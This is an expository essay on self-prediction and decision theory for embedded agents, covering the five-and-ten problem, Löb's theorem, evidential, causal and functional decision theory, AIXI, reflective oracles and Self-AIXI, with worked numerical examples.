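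Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in expecting that, when an action depends on a prediction of it, generally no possible prediction will come true. Suppose there are n possible predictions, and a rule assigns one of the n predicted outcomes to each. No prediction comes true under (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of all such rules, which is a quarter when n is 2 and approaches 37% as n grows. People and machines do not follow rules drawn at random, but the calculation shows that feedback alone does not usually produce a contradiction.

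Ismael first explains that Laplace's intellect needs the total state of the universe, which a predictor inside the universe can never be sure it has. However many facts it collects, they don't establish that there is nothing else. Relativity makes the problem worse, because influences from places too distant to have affected the predictor so far may still reach the box before it flashes. Ismael adds that the prediction affects what it predicts, so any calculation of what the box will do has to include the prediction as one of the causes.

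The lack of total knowledge is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intellect could exist inside the universe, but it doesn't explain why prediction fails with the box. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives a short computer program that asks the user to predict "true" or "false" and then prints the opposite. The user can read every line and still cannot enter a correct prediction. Dorst makes a similar point about explanations that rely on measurement error. An engineer could build the box so that small differences in its parts don't change which light comes on, and a predictor with slightly imperfect measurements would then know enough. Interference is therefore the stronger part of Ismael's explanation. It also fits Ismael's observation that the box is easy to predict when someone else supplies its input.

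Victor Gijsbers gives a third explanation, based on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops".

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács defends Gijsbers and concludes that a predictor would fail if something in the universe could run its method. That thing could work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite, even if nobody revealed the prediction and the predictor was disembodied and outside the universe.

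Syrakos replies that Turing's result concerns unlimited time. Anyone can find out what a program will have done after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps, and the box flashes at a known time. This is a fair objection to using Turing's theorem directly, but Turing's argument can be adapted to a deadline. Suppose some method could predict the yes-or-no answer of any program in fewer steps than the program itself takes. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and outputs the opposite. The method would finish before the program did, because it is only one part of the program's run, and its prediction would be wrong. So no such method exists, and Turing's argument still limits how quickly a program's answer can be predicted. This limit matters for any system meant to forecast its own behaviour.

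It still isn't needed to explain the box. When the predictor prints 0 by default, anyone can calculate that the action will be 1, so the outcome is computable. Takács reports that Rummens dismisses Gijsbers's argument as a mathematical construction with no bearing on human agents. Takács answers with a version of MacKay's clockwork brain, in which a computer calculates Peter's next decision from a complete description of his brain and shows him the result on a monitor. Reading the result changes his brain, so the description is out of date. A new calculation would give him something new to read, and so on.

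This shows that the prediction is out of date, but not that it is wrong. If the monitor shows that Peter will help a neighbour mend a shed, and he was looking forward to it, he may read the prediction and still go. Self-prediction fails in this way only if reading the result changes the decision. Syrakos is therefore right to conclude from the paradox only that nobody can make a prediction and at the same time act to disprove it.

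### What a system can still predict about itself

The box makes a prediction false only because it receives the prediction. A computer can correctly predict at nine o'clock which word it will display at ten, as long as the software that chooses the word doesn't use the prediction to choose a different one. Ismael's examples show how much the effect of a prediction on its subject can vary. A forecast of the tides has almost no effect on them, but a published election forecast influences who turns out to vote, and traders act on each other's predictions of share prices.

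A system can also make a rough prediction about itself, such as "The screen will show either yes or no within a second", which may be true whichever word appears. Syrakos notes that a computer has to describe itself coarsely anyway, because its smallest unit of storage, the bit, is made of many atoms. The delivery robot's go-home rule is a coarse self-description.

A computer can also predict its own answers using probabilities, if nothing reacts to them. If its records show that it answers "no" to 70% of questions of a certain type, it can use that figure for the next one. But the box could make the forecasts badly wrong by always flashing the colour announced as less likely. Some theories of idealised agents avoid the contradiction by letting the machines themselves randomise.

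None of these limits prevents a program from containing its own full source code. It might seem that the code would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on without end. An instruction in English shows the way out:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the same instruction. The phrase appears once as a command and once as the material the command works on, so it needs no further copies. Programmers call a program that prints its own code in this way a quine. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved more generally that, given any program that does something with a description of a program, one can construct another that does the same thing with its own description. The program that defeats the fast predictor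 relies on this result.

Source code can be this compact because it contains only the program's rules, not the contents of its memory, which change at every step and may take up far more space. MIRI's argument that an agent has no room for a fully detailed model of itself concerns a description that includes the memory. The code and the input together determine everything a deterministic program will do, but working that out takes time.

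A program cannot get its answer early by simulating its own run step by step, because the simulation takes at least as long as the run. Suppose a program has to simulate its entire run before it displays an answer, and the run takes 1,000 steps. Even if the program needs only one step to simulate each step, the simulation uses all 1,000 and leaves none for displaying the answer. The same is true of any other finite number, so the program never finishes. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, then after a million steps the program has reproduced only the first 100,000 steps of its run, which it has already been through. A separate, faster computer could simulate the program's steps before the program reaches them.

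Syrakos describes how such a simulation gets stuck. A computer in a sealed room has to predict whether the last domino in a row will fall and signal its prediction by moving a block with a mechanical arm. It simulates everything in the room, including itself, moment by moment. To simulate the arm's movement, it needs its own prediction, but that prediction concerns a later moment that the simulation hasn't reached. The computer could guess the result, continue, and correct the guess later. If the block has no effect on the dominoes, one correction is enough. But if the block holds up the last domino whenever the computer signals a fall, and lets it drop otherwise, the guesses alternate forever.

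A program can sometimes prove in advance what it will output by reasoning about its code without running it. If every path through the code ends by displaying "no", the program can find this out by inspecting the last instruction on each path, however long the earlier calculations would take. No shortcut of this sort can work for every program, since a program could apply the shortcut to itself and then output the opposite of what it predicted.

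## An agent that can prove what it will choose

A program that can prove things about its own code may make a bad choice because of what it proves. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and its only goal is money. It should take the $10. To work that out, it compares what would happen if it took each bill, but it will take only one. If it can prove which one, it has to reason about taking the other while able to prove that it won't.

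### How the agent ends up with $5

Demski and Garrabrant set up the problem as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program searches for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

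The search may unexpectedly find something in favour of the 5. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent doesn't take the 10, the statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true.

Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that the agent searches for long enough to find it.
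2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

This doesn't yet show that S has a proof. By Löb's theorem (1955), a proof system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent's own proof system can reproduce the four steps, because they rely only on the code of the two programs. S therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5.

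Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no error. The agent rejects the 10 because of a statement that is true only because it rejects the 10. Thinking longer doesn't help, and an agent that never takes the 10 never gets the evidence that would correct it. Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited memory and speed.

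Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example can look rigged, since a proof can only push this agent towards the 5. They consider a fairer agent, which acts on the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the true payoffs follow easily from the universe's code. But if someone replaces the universe with a program that behaves identically and is much harder to analyse, the agent may take the 5, because the proof of the true payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does.

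Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from another program. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything.) The agent checks that the proof is valid and then acts on it, so a hostile program can steer it into a bad action without stating anything false.

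In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the failure to the comparison between actions. An agent whose goal is to get at least $7 only has to prove that the action it is about to take will bring in at least $7. A spurious proof can't mislead it, because it takes that action, and a false statement about the result would have a counterexample. An agent that maximises money also needs to know how much the action it rejects would bring in, and that amount is never tested because the agent doesn't take the action. An agent that keeps to a default option unless it can prove that another is better has the same weakness. If its default is to take the $10, it may prove that doing so would bring in $1, and take the $5 instead.

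Slepnev proposed a repair called playing chicken, in which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. The agent can easily prove from the universe's code that taking the 10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the 10 pays 0, it could prove that it doesn't take the 10, and the rule would then make it take the 10. A sound proof system never proves a falsehood, so the spurious proof can't exist, provided the agent searches long enough to combine the two results. The rule works because the agent, like the box with the red and green lights, would contradict any proof it found that it won't take an action.

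### Conditioning on an action that won't happen

Most AI systems work with probabilities instead of proofs, but they can run into the same trouble. The usual way to work out what to expect from an action A is to condition on it. The probability of a result B, given A, is

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain it won't take the 10, both numbers on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't avoid this by being unsure what it will do, because it is certain of every logical truth. If it knows its own code and inputs, it knows what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that the standard formula leaves out actions with probability zero. An agent that starts out certain it will take the 5 therefore never considers the 10.

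If the agent is slightly unsure what it will choose, it can divide by the probability of each action, but the answer can still be absurd. Suppose the agent thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that repairs would cost $1,000. It then expects to be $990 worse off if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. The rarity of cosmic rays makes no difference, because conditioning on taking the $10 makes the damage certain. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) attribute the error to confusing what could in fact lead the agent to take an action with what would follow if it took it.

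A more promising remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability, epsilon. Eventually it takes the 10 and learns that doing so yields 10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents this as the probabilistic counterpart of playing chicken. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

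An agent that explores learns what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no reason to punish a one-off, so the agent could learn from its experiments that stealing benefits it. But if stealing were its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

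The same thing can happen between two copies of one agent that play the prisoner's dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that the copies normally cooperate, but each defects at random, independently of the other, in 1% of rounds. An agent that keeps records will find that its defections earned 2.98 on average and its cooperation 1.98, because the other copy nearly always cooperated. It concludes that defection earns one more point and starts defecting by default. The other copy does the same, so both now earn about 1. Further exploration won't restore cooperation, since a copy that cooperates at random will usually meet a defector and get nothing.

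### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

Decision theories are attempts at a general rule for which timeline an agent should build for each action. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the procedure these theories share. For each action, the agent alters its world model to represent how things would be if it took that action, and calculates the expected value of the result. It then takes the action with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the altered models to notes on scratch paper, which are useful for a moment and may contain very little detail.

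The theories differ in how they alter the model. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, so everything that the action is evidence for changes with it. Causal decision theory intervenes on the action, so only its effects change. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so everything that depends on that output changes, including what any copy of the agent does and any accurate prediction of the agent. In the table, V is the value of the outcome, E is the expected value and "do" marks an intervention.

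| Theory | Value of action a | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | E(V given action = a) | Takes one box | Doesn't smoke |
| Causal | E(V given do(action = a)) | Takes both boxes | Smokes |
| Functional | E(V given do(output of the decision procedure = a)) | Takes one box | Smokes |

In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Conditioning on the agent's choice gives an expected $990,000 for the closed box alone and $11,000 for both. Functional decision theory gives the same figures, because the predictor's model of the agent has to produce the same output as the agent, apart from her errors.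 A causal agent treats the contents as fixed, so it values taking both boxes at $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the closed box is full. It therefore takes both and usually finds the closed box empty.

In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. This is the same mistake as avoiding the bridge on a mild day because of the dispatchers' records. The lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, so a functional agent smokes, as a causal agent does.

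Many causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how it reasons, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it causes or by how well agents who make that choice tend to do.

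Defenders of evidential decision theory argue that a smoker with enough self-knowledge would already have noticed its urge to smoke, so giving in would tell it nothing new about the lesion. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that this defence doesn't cover. A trading agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. She asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the request pays, since payment would be proof that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of $0.6 million, because the researcher can't profit from writing to it.

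### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

An intervention doesn't involve dividing by the probability of the action, so a causal agent can consider taking the 10 even when it is certain that it won't. But its model needs to contain the action as a single item that the intervention can set. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of an embedded agent would contain transistors instead, with no obvious boundary around "the action". A model without the transistors may also leave out something that matters, such as the fact that one action requires so much computation that the agent might overheat.

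Functional decision theory has a harder problem, because an agent whose code outputs 5 has to suppose that the code outputs 10 when it considers the alternative. For a given input, the output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Someone who supposes that this sum is 7337 has to decide what else to change, such as the value of 6288 + 1049 or the readings on every calculator. Ordinary logic can't settle this, since anything follows from a contradiction, which is how the spurious proof arose. These suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of them.

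Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a diagram of how each relevant mathematical fact affects everything else. Scientists can learn causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. The connection between exact copies of an agent seems clear, because they must all give the same output. For agents that are only similar, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that one agent's control over another should fall sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they can't say how.

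People have no trouble taking the $10, even when they know in advance that they will. Asked to imagine taking the $5, someone might say, "I'd have to be blind." Demski and Garrabrant point out that this forecast is strange but harmless, because the person still concludes that the $5 is worse. The problem also looks easy from outside, where one can swap one agent program for another and see which earns more. But this comparison depends on dividing the universe into an agent and everything else, and an agent inside the universe can't simply observe that division. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect advanced AI systems to take the $5. They use the example to argue that nobody has yet explained how an agent that is part of its world makes choices, even between two sums of money.

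### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers would say that the agent's mistake was to predict its own choice at all. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that someone making a decision should have no probabilities for the available options, because a person chooses the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may". Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a similar view with an argument about betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She should be willing to pay any price up to $10, since she can make sure of winning. If betting odds measure belief, she is already certain that she will order red. Levi holds that an option is available only if the chooser regards it as a serious possibility, so white is no longer an option and she has nothing left to decide. He accepts that she could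 have probabilities for her choices without contradicting herself, but thinks they would be useless to her.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that betting odds don't measure belief when the bet affects the outcome. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of a man who is confident he will fall asleep tonight until someone offers him a million dollars to do so. Hájek also argues that a person can be certain of choosing rationally and still need time to work out which choice is rational. And someone who is certain he won't order white wine is still able to order it.

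Hájek's best argument is that a ban on predicting one's own choice would also rule out other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and knows that his wife will worry if, and only if, he goes to Iraq. Under the ban, he could have no opinion about how likely she is to worry. Similarly, someone who knows all about two people facing decisions, but doesn't know which of them she is, would have to give up her forecasts for both.

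Spohn's argument from uselessness is more plausible for an ideal reasoner than for one with limited time. MuZero's probabilities for its own moves don't make any move better, but they affect whether the search evaluates a move accurately.

James Joyce also disagreed with Levi. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains that Joyce thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. On his account, a person becomes more confident that she will choose an option as it looks better to her, and she has decided once she is certain. While deciding, she is free to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words, because what Joyce calls a belief about a decision is what others call an intention. Ratoff (2024) goes further than Joyce and argues that practical reasoning is just predicting what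 one will do.

Joyce nevertheless agrees with Levi's side that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. The agent that takes the $5 makes a similar mistake. Its low estimate of the payoff from taking the $10 depends on its not taking the $10, and it then uses that estimate as a reason not to take it.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) explains how someone can avoid this mistake and still be certain of what she will do. She separates the question of whether I will do something, which calls for evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which calls for reasons for doing it. Answering one doesn't answer the other. Suppose a friend who knows me well says that I will decide to adopt a child, and I believe her completely. I still have to make the decision, and as I come to see the reasons for it, my confidence in her forecast can only grow.

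Hieronymi argues that a future can be certain and still be open in the sense a decision requires, which is that it depends on the decision. This is her reply to the objection that a decision requires an open future and that an open future can't be certain. For example, someone who is sure that she will marry her partner faces a certain future that depends entirely on her decision. Uncertainty doesn't make a future open in this sense, since someone with a 30% chance of developing an incurable illness may be unable to change that future by any decision.

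On this account, self-prediction becomes a problem when people expect to do something other than what they think best. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, knows that if he agrees to write a review, he will never finish it. Hieronymi thinks he should decline, treating his later conduct as a fact to plan around. The delivery robot does the same when it takes the road because it would turn back on the bridge.

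Hieronymi also denies that a decision requires serious thought about the alternative. Someone who concludes that twice two is four rules out the answer "no", but doesn't have to imagine a world in which that answer is true. Likewise, a parent who decides to comfort a child needn't picture walking away. If this is right, deciding doesn't generally require simulating alternatives. Fallenstein's agent with a $7 target is a mechanical example, since it can take the $10 bill after proving one statement about that bill, without working out anything about the $5 bill. But with a $4 target, it might settle for the $5 bill, because either bill meets the target. To choose the better of two options reliably, an agent needs some estimate of what the option it rejects is worth. The estimate can be a single number with no detailed timeline behind it, as long as the number doesn't depend on the agent rejecting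 that option.

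## AIXI and its successors, from predicting the world to predicting oneself

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that estimates the value of each of its options, including the ones it will reject. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a description of ideal intelligence with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build it, but theorists use it as a standard for real agents. It has no self-model, and several groups have since tried to give it one.

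### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI and its surroundings take turns. On turn t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If it plans as far as turn m, its next action is

argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × W

The symbol in brackets shows what each operation ranges over, and argmax picks the action with the highest total. W is the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ.

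Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Every extra bit of length halves its weight, so simple explanations count for more. A program that contradicts what AIXI has seen contributes nothing. Theorists call this way of predicting Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff. The sums and maxima then form a tree of possible futures. At each sum the tree branches over the percepts the world might return, and at each maximum AIXI keeps only the branch with the best action. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* calls the tree calculation an "expectimax" computation and notes that AIXI generally needs unlimited computation for every input.

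Suppose AIXI has two pulls left on a machine with two levers, and only two programs still fit what it has seen. Under both, the left lever pays one coin. The right lever pays nothing according to a 10-bit program and four coins according to a 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With only one pull, AIXI would choose the left lever, because the right one pays an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 coins. With two pulls, it starts with the right lever, because the result tells it which program is correct. If the lever pays nothing, AIXI switches to the left one and gets one coin. If it pays four coins, AIXI pulls it again for four more. Starting on the right therefore pays an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 coins, while starting on the left gives AIXI no information and pays two coins in total.

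The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can greatly change how an agent scores on a measure of intelligence. The measure averages the agent's rewards over all environments, again with more weight on simple ones. For some languages, AIXI scores close to zero while the best possible score is close to one. With others, an agent that does nothing gets almost the best possible score.

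### Outside the world it predicts

MuZero uses its policy to predict its own later moves, but AIXI's rule contains no such prediction. The programs receive AIXI's actions as inputs, like the button presses in Alexei's video game, and give no probability for any action. Later actions appear in the rule only as maxima, so the rule assumes that AIXI will choose perfectly on every future turn. A program could represent a go-home rule that overrides AIXI's commands, because the override happens after AIXI has chosen a command. But nothing in AIXI's own rule represents a fault that would change how AIXI chooses.

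AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses because no program can compute what AIXI will do, so no program can describe a world with AIXI in it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI therefore can't consider itself, or any other AIXI agent, part of its environment. If two AIXI agents meet, nothing guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

It is not entirely clear how badly this would damage AIXI in practice. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth (2025) looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none. Wyeth and Hutter then studied the question together, with both positive and negative results. One agent they studied, Joint AIXI, uses a single Solomonoff mixture to predict its actions and percepts as one stream. Hutter had mentioned this approach in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*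 as the only alternative to his definition that he hadn't ruled out. But Joint AIXI's behaviour still falls outside its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wyeth and Hutter showed that Joint AIXI fails to learn from certain adversarial streams.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a simple failure of this sort. In a string of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but no program generates the odd-numbered bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition, although a normalised version learns it. An uncomputable agent whose screen displayed its last action could produce a string like this.

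Adding the missing agents to the list of hypotheses leads to a regress when there are two players. If player A adds B's policy to the policies it considers possible, A's best policy may change. B then has to add A's new policy, which may change B's, and so on. The players need a set of hypotheses that already includes players who reason with that same set. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what the others will actually do. Their play also comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the other players' policies.

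### An oracle that its own users can ask about

In the theory of computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle for questions about ordinary programs usually can't answer questions about machines that consult it. Answering those takes a stronger oracle, answering questions about machines that consult the stronger oracle takes one stronger still, and so on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this hierarchy in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) by letting the oracle answer at random in some cases.

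A machine can query a reflective oracle about whether the probability that machine M outputs 1 is greater than p, where M may query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer randomly, with whatever probabilities keep its answers consistent.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The only consistent possibility is that the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so its probability equals the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random. If the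 threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

The box with the red and green lights could defeat even a forecast in probabilities. The machine can't defeat the oracle this way because the oracle gives it only a yes or a no. As the chance of a yes rises from 0 to 1, the machine's chance of outputting 1 falls steadily from 1 to 0, so at some point the machine's chance must equal the threshold. Two computers that have to predict each other's contradictory answers can also be made consistent in this way. If each asks the oracle which answer the other is more likely to give, both display "yes" half the time. Their beliefs about each other are then correct, but each predicts the other's answer no better than a coin toss.

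Some machines can run forever without producing an output. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the machine's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge on the oracle's answers, although it can't tell how close it has come. They also proved that nobody could use a reflective oracle to find out which programs halt, because the oracle's random answers remove too much information. A version of AIXI that considers all machines with access to such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. Kusum shows that a predictor built this way belongs to its own set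 of hypotheses and does learn that the even-numbered bits repeat.

### Self-AIXI

An agent with a reflective oracle can still treat its own actions as inputs that it never predicts. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. It keeps separate beliefs about its environment, which it updates when it receives percepts, and about its own policy, which it updates when it sees which actions it has taken. For each possible action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

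This resembles MuZero's use of its policy beyond the first move. As the record of improved choices grows, Self-AIXI learns to predict that it will make such choices, and its estimates take them into account. Looking one step ahead can therefore gradually approach unlimited planning. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions.

One assumption was that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers possible. Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth and colleagues, constructed such a set using a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

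Another assumption, which has turned out to be false in some cases, is roughly that the agent doesn't lose much more reward by relying on its self-prediction after an unusual action than after the actions it expects to take. In the two-lever example, suppose Self-AIXI predicts with certainty that it would return to the left lever after getting nothing from the right, but assigns only a 10% chance to pulling right again after winning four coins. It then values starting on the right at 1.86 coins, less than the two it can get from the left, so it starts on the left. It would in fact pull right again after winning the four coins, but it never learns this because it never starts on the right. It would start there only if it assigned a better than one-in-three chance to pulling right again after a win.

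Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing an environment and a programming language for which Self-AIXI never converges to the best policy, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Looking a fixed number of steps further ahead doesn't help, but an agent that keeps extending its planning horizon avoids the problem. At about the same time, Wyeth also indicated, without a rigorous proof, that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI.

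### Beliefs about universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the world, so it can't use its own actions to learn about other agents that may resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues removed this separation with embedded Bayesian agents, which have beliefs about whole universes. A universe here is a probability distribution over streams of the agent's actions and percepts, and it covers both the agent and its environment.

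The agent gives each universe λ a weight w and averages their predictions, which produces a mixture ρ. For any history h, the mixture has two parts. The self-model, ρ(a given h), predicts the agent's next action, and the environment model, ρ(e given h and a), predicts the percept that follows. When the agent acts, it updates the weights by the rule

w(λ given h and a) = w(λ given h) × λ(a given h) / ρ(a given h)

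A universe gains weight if it assigned the agent's action a higher probability than the mixture did. Each universe also describes the rest of the world, so the agent's action can change what the agent expects from the world. The agent then updates the weights again on the percept.

The ideal version of the agent chooses the policy that would earn the most reward according to the environment model. It doesn't use the self-model to plan, since it assumes, like AIXI, that it will choose well later. A more practical version plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses the self-model for the steps after that.

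This is a self-model in a limited sense. The agent does not have to work out which of several players it is, because one stream of actions in every universe is already labelled as its own. Its self-model depends only on its prior weights and the record of its actions and percepts, not on introspection, so an observer with the same weights, record and oracle would predict the agent equally well.

For such an agent, a grain of truth means that the actual universe, including the agent, has positive weight. Its predictions then converge on the true probabilities, both for percepts and for its own actions. If the actual universe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent's total expected prediction error over all time is at most 100 bits. The condition is hard to meet because the actual universe depends on the agent's beliefs. Different initial weights would make the agent behave differently, which would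 change the universe it has to predict.

Meulemans and colleagues meet it in two ways. One uses reflective oracles, which allow agents to have different prior weights and to plan without limit, but treat machines that never produce an output arbitrarily. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the mixture itself, such as "Is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" This approach leaves out machines that never produce an output, but all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Kusum has since shown that with reflective oracles one can also choose a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its set.

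### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use the same payoffs as Soares and Fallenstein: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. In their repeated version, each agent cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to that possibility, and the remaining probability to the other player's policy being drawn independently from a wide range of policies.

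Defecting against an independent player earns one point more than cooperating, whatever that player does. A copy of the agent will make the same move as the agent, so cooperating with it earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. The agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose the prior probability α that the two agents are copies is 0.1. Both defect at first, but each matching move is evidence that they are copies, since copies always match and independent players may not. After each round of mutual defection, the probability that they are copies is α / (α + (1 − α)m), where m is the share of policies that would have defected in every round so far. Suppose also that 5% of policies always defect against a defector and that, in each round, half of the other policies still defecting switch to cooperation. The game then goes as follows.

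| Mutual defections so far | Probability of a copy | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1.06 | 1.86 | Defect |
| 1 | 17% | 1.10 | 1.75 | Defect |
| 2 | 28% | 1.15 | 1.60 | Defect |
| 3 | 40% | 1.22 | 1.42 | Defect |
| 4 | 50.4% | 1.28 | 1.27 | Cooperate |

In the fifth round, the agent estimates that the other player has a 64% chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates, and a 13% chance if the agent defects. Its move can't affect the other player's, because they move at the same time. The estimates differ only because the agent treats its own move as evidence about the other player, which may be running the same policy. Both agents cooperate from then on. A causal agent would not update on its own move, so it would expect the same chance of cooperation either way and would always defect.

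The outcome depends heavily on α. With α at 0.04, the probability of a copy would level off at about 45%, and two perfect copies would defect forever.

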